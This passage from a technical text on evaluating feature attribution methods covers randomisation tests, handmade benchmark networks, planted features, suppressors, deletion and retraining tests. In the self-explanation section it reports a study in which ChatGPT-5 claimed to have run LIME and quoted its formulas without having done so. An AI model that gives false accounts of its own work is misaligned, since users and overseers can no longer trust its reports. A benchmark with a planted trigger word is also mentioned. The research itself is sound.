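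The second problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map must leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

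They recommend using the test only to check whether a method responds to randomisation at all, never to rank the methods that do. In their own comparison, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP ranked below the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly beat them in a test that blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and tracked the prediction.

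Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test. One repair averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods then lost part of their advantage, although the gap between the best and the worst method shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair drops the comparison of maps. It measures how disordered the scores are, using the entropy ξ of their histogram, and computes the relative increase when the whole network becomes random:

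(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

This version makes a new, though plausible, assumption that a random model should produce a more disordered map. Under it, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. Hedström and colleagues also scored each version from 0 to 1 on how reliably it responds to small and large disturbances. The original did not score highest in any of the 16 settings, but the repaired versions reached only 0.53 to 0.74, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

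The results for Guided Backpropagation still conflict. Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in its maps even at the last step of the original test, where every weight is random, so the objection about intact lower layers doesn't apply. Hedström and colleagues report that all ten of their methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all ten pass if the test is treated as a yes-or-no check. A user can settle the matter for a particular network by randomising all of its weights once and comparing the signed maps from before and after.

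### Networks written by hand

Passing a randomisation test shows that an attribution depends on the model, but the scores could still be wrong. To check them, a researcher needs to know which features the model uses, and designing the data isn't enough for this. *AttributionLab*, a benchmark from 2023, put informative objects both in the centre and at the edge of each image. A network reached 100% accuracy but had learned to use only the objects at the edge. An evaluation that expected scores on the central objects would have marked a correct attribution as wrong.

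One way to know the right answer is to set a network's weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small handmade networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks a single function. Each network is paired with artificial data on which it makes no errors. The simplest network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a number, just as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. A third treats zero as a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of 0.

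Lee and colleagues ran seven methods on 1,000 test cases per network and repeated this five times. The scores below are mean squared errors, so 0 is perfect:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Meaningful zero | Logical AND | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 11.9 | 0.094 | 3.29 |
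| Shapley value sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| LIME, with penalty | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Some of these errors follow from the formulas. Gradient times input always assigns zero attribution to a feature whose value is zero, so it fails badly when zero carries information. When two features cancel, the gradients inside the handmade network drop to zero, and the gradient methods assign zero attribution to both features. Shapley value sampling does better here because it evaluates the network with one feature present and the other removed.

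KernelSHAP's poor result more likely reflects the number of samples or some other setting than a fault in the definition of Shapley values. Shapley value sampling estimates the same quantity and came much closer on AND and OR. Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP struggles because it fits a linear function to a non-linear model. But its regression recovers the exact Shapley values for any model given enough feature combinations, and ten features have only 1,024.

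Which attributions count as correct also depends on the definition of "contribution", which remains disputed even when the model's mechanism is known. Lee and colleagues derived their correct answers by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Occlusion and SHAP, for instance, score the product x₁·x₂ differently, so benchmark designers have to decide which score is right before they can count the other as an error.

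Handmade networks provide stronger evidence when they expose software faults. One XAI-Units network has features that raise the score of every class equally. These features cancel out when the network converts its scores to probabilities, so their attributions should be zero. The DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied after the conversion to probabilities. Applying the step to the scores before the conversion, as the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, reduced the error to 0. An analyst comparing DeepLIFT with SHAP on a real classifier could have mistaken this fault for a genuine disagreement between the methods.

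The benchmark also includes a small language model fine-tuned to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the version that responds most reliably, removing one word at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger. Shapley value sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work explaining that Integrated Gradients does badly with text because its path runs through points between two words, which don't correspond to any real word. The perfect score for removing single words is partly due to the test's design, because the response depends on one word and nothing else can replace it.

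### Features planted in the data

A researcher can also train an ordinary network, rather than write one by hand, on data where only a known feature predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, do this in two steps. They first keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image can predict them. They then add a visible change, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that doesn't use the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one that reaches 95% must be using it.

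The relabelling corrects a weakness in earlier benchmarks. In a 2020 study, another team gave dogs one kind of background and birds another, and assumed that attributions for a network trained on these images should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that such a network could classify well from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so nobody could know which pixels the attributions should highlight.

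In one experiment, researchers collected photos of easily confused bird species and trained 100 networks with five kinds of change: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. For the 70 networks that passed 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the changed region. When that region covered 40% of the image, a random map would put 40% of its attribution there. SHAP did better than Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, but it put only 69% there on average, about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

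The results were often better when the watermark was present than when it was absent, although its absence is just as good a reason for a negative prediction. LIME hides parts of an image, which can easily remove a watermark but can't create one. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat an attribution as correct if it points to where the watermark would have been.

They also varied r to test cases where the original photo carries some information. If a network is always right, the mark alone gives 100% accuracy, the original photo alone gives at most r, and guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the two orders in which the mark and photo can be added, the mark's Shapley share of the accuracy above chance is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, for example, its share is at least 70%. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other changes.

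Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles could predict the label, and the network reached over 97% accuracy. Some researchers use attention weights as attributions. In this test, articles received 10.3% of the total attention weight, averaged over 11 training runs, compared with their 7.9% share of the words.

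*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces an artificial image collection of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The experimenter can re-render any bird without its beak and measure how far the network's score drops. A bird without a beak would normally be an out-of-distribution input, so the 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts allow. The drop in score then serves as the true importance of the beak.

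This measure assumes that each part acts separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of a real network. It underrates redundant parts, just as occlusion did with the capped sum. A second FunnyBirds measure accounts for redundancy by crediting an attribution for matching any set of parts that would be enough to identify the species.

Mamalakis and colleagues built a climate science benchmark from artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with realistic correlations between places. They defined the target as a sum of known non-linear functions, one for each grid point, so the true contribution of each point is the value of its function, with both a sign and a size. A network learned the relationship almost perfectly, and methods that estimate contributions, such as Integrated Gradients, matched the true values better than the plain gradient did. However, the target has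 no interactions between places, so the benchmark leaves out one of the main reasons these methods disagree.

### Spurious cues that nobody suspects

Zhou and colleagues knew where the watermark was, so they could add up the attribution scores inside it. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray model relies on some artefact doesn't know which artefact to look for. If it did, it could compare the model's predictions with and without the artefact and wouldn't need an attribution.

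In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a network's reliance on an artefact to somebody who had not been told about it. They trained networks on medical and other images with planted artefacts and confirmed that the networks relied on the artefacts. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that don't look like an object, such as a blurred background. The attribution methods also highlighted artefacts in networks that did not use them.

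This result fits the husky and wolf experiment, because snow is easy to recognise and many of the students had thought of it before they saw LIME's explanations. Blur has no location of its own, so a map that highlights the background of a blurred photo looks the same whether the network uses the blur or the trees. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit with watermarks. SHAP detected large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people are likely to miss the small ones.

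Attributions that highlight nothing suspicious are only weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on spurious cues. When an attribution does highlight a suspicious region, the analyst can test whether the model relies on it by editing the region and running the model again.

### Suppressor variables

In most of these benchmarks, a feature with no link to the label should get no credit. This rule fails for suppressor variables, which predict nothing on their own but help the model make better use of another feature.

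Suppose a model estimates the cargo of a truck from its total weight and its empty weight. The correct formula is

cargo = total weight − empty weight

Suppose the cargo and empty weight are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 10 tonnes and the same spread. The empty weight is then uncorrelated with the cargo. Total weight alone explains only half of the variance in cargo, but a model that also uses the empty weight predicts the cargo exactly.

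One truck weighs 23 tonnes loaded and 12 tonnes empty, so it carries 11 tonnes, 1 more than average. Marginal SHAP gives the total weight +3 and the empty weight −2. Conditional SHAP takes into account that trucks with a total weight of 23 tonnes carry 11.5 tonnes on average, and that the empty weight alone does not help predict the cargo. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives +1.25 and −0.25. Both versions give the empty weight a nonzero score even though it is unrelated to the target, and so does the gradient, which is (1, −1).

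Haufe, Wilming and colleagues regard this as an error. They think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and they have shown that many popular methods violate this condition when features share noise. Their concern comes partly from brain imaging, where a researcher may take a high score to mean that a brain region responds to the task, when the model only uses that region to subtract noise from another. The same misreading in the truck example would be to conclude that heavier trucks carry less.

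The opposing argument is that the model does use the empty weight. Raising that input by a tonne lowers the output by a tonne, and an attribution of zero would hide this. If faithfulness means reflecting what the model uses, crediting a suppressor is correct, and a benchmark that penalises it measures whether the scores describe the data rather than whether they are faithful. This resembles the earlier debate over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data, but here conditional SHAP doesn't satisfy the critics either.

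Suppressors are an exception to Zhou and colleagues' rule that relying on features independent of the label can only harm performance. The rule holds for the white border they add to random images, because the border is unrelated to everything else in the picture, but it fails for the empty weight. An analyst who finds a high score on a feature that doesn't correlate with the label should therefore check for a suppressor before reporting a fault in the model or the method. If accuracy drops when the model is retrained without the feature, the feature was probably correcting for something.

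### From built cases to a real task

Success on a handmade network doesn't guarantee success on a trained one, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained networks on the same artificial data, the error of Integrated Gradients on cancelling features fell from 0.175 on the handmade network to 0.060 on the trained one. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients drop to zero. On logical OR, the error of gradient times input fell from 3.29 to 0.07. The trained networks computed nearly the same functions as the handmade ones, so much of the handmade networks' error came from their particular weights.

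KernelSHAP and LIME without a penalty made larger errors on cancelling features when the network was trained. Some of the increase may come from the trained network's imperfect predictions, since the expected scores are for a network that predicts perfectly.

The same doubt affects the image tests in XAI-Units. Three gradient methods put about 95% of their scores on the foreground object for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches from all over an image. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer is freer to use the background. If so, the 70% figure may reflect how that network works rather than a failure of the methods.

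Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on the task itself. A bank could give its loan files random labels, add a column that reveals the new label, train its usual type of model and check whether each attribution method ranks that column first. If a method doesn't, the bank has a good reason not to use it, because it failed with the bank's own features, software and settings. Passing proves less, because a single column that fully determines the label is much easier to find than the twenty correlated columns in the real model. Keeping 80% of the original labels would bring the test closer to the real task, but the correct answer would then be a range, because the model could also rely on the old columns.

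## Faithfulness tests that remove or restore features

A test with a planted feature shows whether a method can find that feature, but not whether its attribution for a real applicant or photo is faithful. Researchers usually check faithfulness by changing the input. They remove the features that the attribution ranks highest and record how far the model's output falls. If the output hardly moves, the attribution probably missed what the model uses.

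### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues described two such tests in the paper that introduced RISE. Deletion needs a trained model, an image and its saliency map:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability after each step.
3. When no pixels are left, plot the probability against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

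A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scoring first, so a large area is good.

The insertion test starts from a blurred image because, on a plain grey canvas, the sharp edges of an oval patch of restored pixels could make it look like a balloon to the classifier. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant instead of blurring them because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the probability would hardly fall.

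The same procedure works for text. Take the review "a superb, moving film" and a model whose probability of "positive" depends only on the two adjectives. The probability is 0.95 with both, 0.90 with only one and 0.50 with neither. If absent words are deleted, SHAP gives each adjective 0.225 and the other two words 0. Suppose a second method gives 0.30 to "superb", 0.10 to "film", 0.05 to "moving" and 0 to "a".

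| Words removed | Left, SHAP order | Probability | Left, second method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a superb moving film | 0.95 | a superb moving film | 0.95 |
| 1 | a moving film | 0.90 | a moving film | 0.90 |
| 2 | a film | 0.50 | a moving | 0.90 |
| 3 | a | 0.50 | a | 0.50 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.50 | nothing | 0.50 |

With the points joined by straight lines, the area under the deletion curve is 0.66 for SHAP and 0.76 for the second method, so SHAP does better. The insertion areas are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.87, because "superb" alone already brings the probability to 0.90. No order of these four words gives a deletion area below 0.66, so areas are only comparable between methods tested on the same predictions.

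On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these areas for a standard network, ResNet-50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE may have benefited from making its maps by setting pixels to zero, as the deletion test does. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps improved the deletion score, while more spread-out maps improved the insertion score. It argues that deletion is the better test because its altered images stay close to the original, but this is true only of the early steps, since the image is blank by the end of the curve.

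### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often use a pair of measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let p be the probability of the class the model originally predicted, x the whole text and r the highest-scoring words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the words the attribution method selected. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

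If r is just "superb", both measures are 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The word is enough for a positive prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on it, because "moving" can replace it. With two words, SHAP selects both adjectives and scores 0.45 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. The second method selects "superb" and "film" and scores 0.05 on both.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. (Their formula also includes the case where r is empty, so anyone reusing published values should check whether the sum was divided by five or six.) They compared three ways of scoring words with random scores, using networks built on the language model BERT. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

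| Scores from | Film reviews | Fact checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

The random row gives a baseline for the others. For fact checking, attention weights were hardly better than random scores, and for sentence pairs their sufficiency was worse than random. LIME scored best throughout, but the test favors it because it also learns its scores by deleting words. For a weaker model that read reports of medical trials, all four comprehensiveness scores were between −0.002 and 0.046, too close together to compare the methods well.

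### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

A deletion curve uses only the order of the features. Occlusion gives each adjective in the review a score of 0.05, far below SHAP's 0.225, yet the two methods have identical curves. Faithfulness correlation uses the scores themselves. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it over subsets S of a fixed size:

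corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S set to the baseline) )

The analyst draws random subsets of, for example, ten features and sets one subset at a time to the baseline. The analyst then computes the correlation, across subsets, between the drop in output and the sum of the subset's attribution scores. The best value is 1. The review has only six pairs of words, so an analyst can test them all. SHAP gets 0.84 and the second method gets 0.46. An image has far too many subsets to test them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may estimate the correlation poorly.

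The correlation also depends on the size of the subsets. With single words instead of pairs, SHAP's correlation rises from 0.84 to 1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that the measure is defined only if both quantities vary. If a network classifies a photo with such high confidence that hiding any ten pixels doesn't change its output, the correlation can't be computed.

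Correlation also ignores scale. Occlusion scores 0.84 on the pairs, the same as SHAP, although its scores add up to 0.10 and the output falls by 0.45 when all the words go. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ Iᵢ·φᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change that the analyst subtracts from the input, and the best possible infidelity is 0. The first term is the drop in the model's output that the attribution predicts, and the second is the drop that occurs. For the review, Iᵢ is 1 for each removed word and 0 for the rest. If the analyst removes one word at a time, infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 0.015 for SHAP. If the analyst removes all four words at once, it is 0 for SHAP and (0.10 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.12 for occlusion.

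Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Occlusion has the lowest infidelity when single features are removed, the gradient when one feature is changed by a tiny amount, and SHAP when subsets are drawn according to the Shapley weights. The choice of I therefore largely determines which method scores best, so the analyst should base it on the question being asked and fix it before seeing any results.

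Differences in units can also make the comparison invalid. The formula multiplies φ by the change in the input, so φ must be a score per unit of change, like a gradient. Integrated Gradients scores are already multiplied by the distance from the baseline, so using them unchanged would multiply twice. Yeh and colleagues adjust for this and report the two kinds of score separately.

The main image experiment tested attributions by removing random squares from the images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, KernelSHAP had an infidelity of 5.8 (lower is better), while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both had 16. An attribution built to minimise infidelity was bound to do well, and it scored 2.3.

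They also ran a small study in which 16 people used an attribution to judge whether a model relied on a photo or on its caption. People were right 88% of the time with an attribution optimised for low infidelity, and 47 to 53% of the time with the other three, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But for the optimised attribution, they had defined I as the left or right half of the picture, which matched the two possible answers.

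### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

All these tests run the model on altered inputs, such as a photo full of grey holes or a review cut down to the word "a". The output may fall because the model has lost information it needs, or because the altered input is out-of-distribution. In the second case, the drop is weak evidence of how much the removed features mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photos altered the same way reached 63.5%. So only about 13 of the 76 points lost came from missing information, and the rest came from showing the network a kind of image it had never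 seen.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average.
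4. Do the same for the top 30, 50, 70 and 90%.

In ROAR, the faster accuracy falls as the top pixels are removed, the better the attribution. The study covered three image datasets and included a version that keeps the top pixels and removes the others. This required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 training runs. The amount of training limits who can use ROAR. For that reason, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it only on CIFAR-10.

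These are the results for Food-101, a collection of food photos on which the unaltered network reached 84.5%:

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after removing the top 90% | Accuracy after keeping only the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 82.4% |
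| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 74.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3% | 73.1% |

In the removal test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at nearly every level of removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Both discard the sign, so the test also removes pixels with strongly negative scores. But squaring the scores of a single map raised the basic methods only slightly above random, and Hooker and colleagues do not explain the rest of the improvement.

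SmoothGrad's results look contradictory. Networks trained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, or only the 10% it ranked lowest, were almost as accurate as one trained on whole photos. That accuracy was the best result in the table for the top pixels but the worst for the bottom ones, which should be the least informative. Either the photos contain an enormous amount of redundant information, or these networks were learning from something other than the remaining pixels.

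*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) suggested that a network retrained on images with pixels removed might use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution method always marks the outline of a pizza for removal, the round hole still shows that the photo contains a pizza.

ROAR also evaluates a different model from the one the attribution explains, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. Hooker and colleagues accept that the models differ but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. But if accuracy doesn't fall, the removed features may still have mattered to the original model. Suppose every positive review contained both "superb" and "moving", and the original model used only "superb". A model retrained without "superb" would use "moving" instead and lose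 no accuracy, so ROAR would count a correct attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues expect such redundancy to show up as a sharp fall in accuracy once the last redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

The experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrates this difference, though they interpreted it differently. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them related to the label, and ranked the 12 unrelated features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if this worst possible ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features. They took this as support for retraining.

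But the 12 features shared noise with the other four, which made them suppressors, like the truck's empty weight. The original model did use these features, and the quick fall largely reflected that. ROAR, like conditional SHAP, suits questions about the data better than questions about one bank's model.

### Filling the gaps without retraining

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, confirmed that the shape of the missing region reveals the class. They trained a network on masks that record only which pixels an attribution method removed. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos.

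They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the gaps have been filled, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class, which determines the ROAR result. The first term on the right is the contribution of the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is what the mask itself reveals about the class. The third would offset the second, but it drops to zero when the mask can be recovered from the image, such as when every gap has the same colour.

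The ROAD test, short for "remove and debias", fills the gaps left by removed pixels so that they are hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4·0.6/6 + 4·0.3/12 = 0.5. Where several missing pixels touch, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averages. Finally, it runs the original network on the filled images, without retraining, and measures accuracy.

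To check it, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and correlated the rankings:

| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
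| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings. With interpolation, the rankings mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference. Evaluating one method on the same hardware took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. As a further check, the team trained more than 1,000 networks on Food-101 and got similar results.

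Higher consistency doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because two tests can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD. An earlier sign of this appeared in the results of the 2021 study that ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the study's own method, but the two were about equal once that method's maps were smoothed. A likely reason for the bias is that neighbouring pixels are similar. Removing scattered pixels loses little information because their neighbours show much the same thing, but removing a solid patch takes out the neighbours too. A smooth map can therefore score better even if the network relies on fine detail.

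Interpolation also only works for images, where a missing pixel is close to the average of its neighbours. You can't recover a missing income in a table or a missing word in a sentence by averaging what's next to it.

### Language models that explain their own record matching

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied language models that decide whether records from two databases refer to the same product or customer when the descriptions differ slightly. The model's reply can also include how important each field was, with almost no extra computation. Such a self-explanation may be plausible without being faithful. An earlier paper by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed a removal check. If a self-explanation lists certain words as essential, the model shouldn't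 be able to make the same prediction without them.

Teofili and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets covering subjects such as cameras, beers and restaurants. Two datasets described invented books and car parts, which the models couldn't have seen in training. A third invented dataset, meant as a stress test, had 210 fields per pair of records. The models scored either whole fields or single words in response to a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request with ten worked examples.

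The study compared these scores with those from Lemon and Certa, two post hoc methods designed for record matching. Lemon works like LIME. Certa copies values from a third record into one of the two records being compared until the prediction flips, and scores each field by how often it had to be changed to cause the flip.

To test faithfulness, the team removed the top 10, 20, 33, 50, 70 and 90% of fields or words from every pair in the dataset and plotted a deletion curve of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A smaller area under the curve indicates a more faithful explanation. The area for self-explanations was between 0.15 and 0.32 for fields and between 0.13 and 0.31 for words. Lemon and Certa stayed below 0.1 for all three models.

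Records with missing fields may be unlike the models' training data, so the size of these areas is hard to interpret, but the test removed fields in the same way for every explanation. The post hoc methods have an advantage because they compute their scores by altering records and measuring how the prediction changes, which is close to what the test does. That is also the reason to use them, since a self-explanation involves no such experiment.

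The self-explanations were also unstable. Rankings of fields for the same pair under different prompts had a Kendall's τ of about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. The scores for whole fields were often nearly uncorrelated with the average scores of the words inside them.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model 20 times how it had computed its scores. Claude described a simple rule, in which fields that differ count as positive and fields that agree count as negative, and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted the formulas, but some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different procedures for different records. LIME needs many predictions on altered inputs, and none of the models had made any.

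Post hoc methods score better but need many calls to the language model for each pair of records, which the study describes as prohibitive. It proposes a compromise, Ellmer, which collects self-explanations from all three prompts, keeps the features that appear most often near the top, and has Lemon or Certa alter only those. This cut the number of calls by up to a factor of ten, with faithfulness comparable to that of the full methods. Ellmer widens the search if the selected features receive too little of the total attribution, but it could still miss an important field if the selected ones pass that threshold.

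## Why faithfulness tests rank methods differently

A deletion test compares the faithfulness of two conflicting attributions. On the bank's score, f = 3·x₁ + x₂, the ranking depends on the value that replaces a removed feature.

The applicant has x = (1, 4) and a score of 7. The gradient, (3, 1), ranks savings first, while gradient times input, (3, 4), ranks years in the job first. Each order gives a curve with three points, and a smaller area is better:

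| Replacement | Removed first | Score after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Savings | 7, 4, 0 | 3.75 |
| Zero | Years in job | 7, 3, 0 | 3.25 |
| Average applicant | Savings | 7, 5.5, 5 | 5.75 |
| Average applicant | Years in job | 7, 6.5, 5 | 6.25 |

Gradient times input ranks above the gradient when the test replaces features with zeros, but below it when the test replaces them with averages. The model is a known formula that works the same way for all inputs, so out-of-distribution inputs can't explain the reversal.

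Replacing feature i with a value rᵢ lowers a linear score by wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The area is smallest when the features with the largest drops are replaced first. Replacing features with zeros gives drops of 3 and 4, which are the gradient times input scores. Replacing them with averages gives drops of 1.5 and 0.5, which are the SHAP values. The gradient's order gives the smallest area in the second test only because both of this applicant's values are 0.5 above average. For an applicant with x = (0.6, 5.5), the drops would be 0.3 and 2, and the gradient's order would no longer give the smallest area.

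### Eleven replacements on one network

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models with any number of features. When the test replaces features with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE reach the smallest possible deletion area because they all rank features by wᵢ·xᵢ. Their second proposition states that the gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by wᵢ, are the best methods when the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature.

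The second proposition has a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. If the test disturbs the applicant's savings first, the average scores are 7, 8.5 and 9, and the area is 8.25. If it disturbs years in the job first, they are 7, 7.5 and 9, and the area is 7.75, so the gradient's order, which starts with savings, does worse. The proposition is correct if the test subtracts the noise. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, that the best method changes with the replacement.

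Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 photos. They compared 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The methods' deletion rankings changed a great deal with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

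Linear models give no reason to expect insertion to be the better test, even though its ranking barely changed. On the bank's score, insertion reverses just as deletion does. Ranking years in the job first wins by 3.75 to 3.25 with zeros, and ranking savings first wins by 6.25 to 5.75 with averages.

To explain this result, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from its nearest training image in the network's internal activations. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it. They conclude that insertion mostly rewards maps that quickly bring the images back close to the training data, whatever the replacement. This is plausible, though they didn't test it separately. With a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was less stable.

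### Removing information without making strange images

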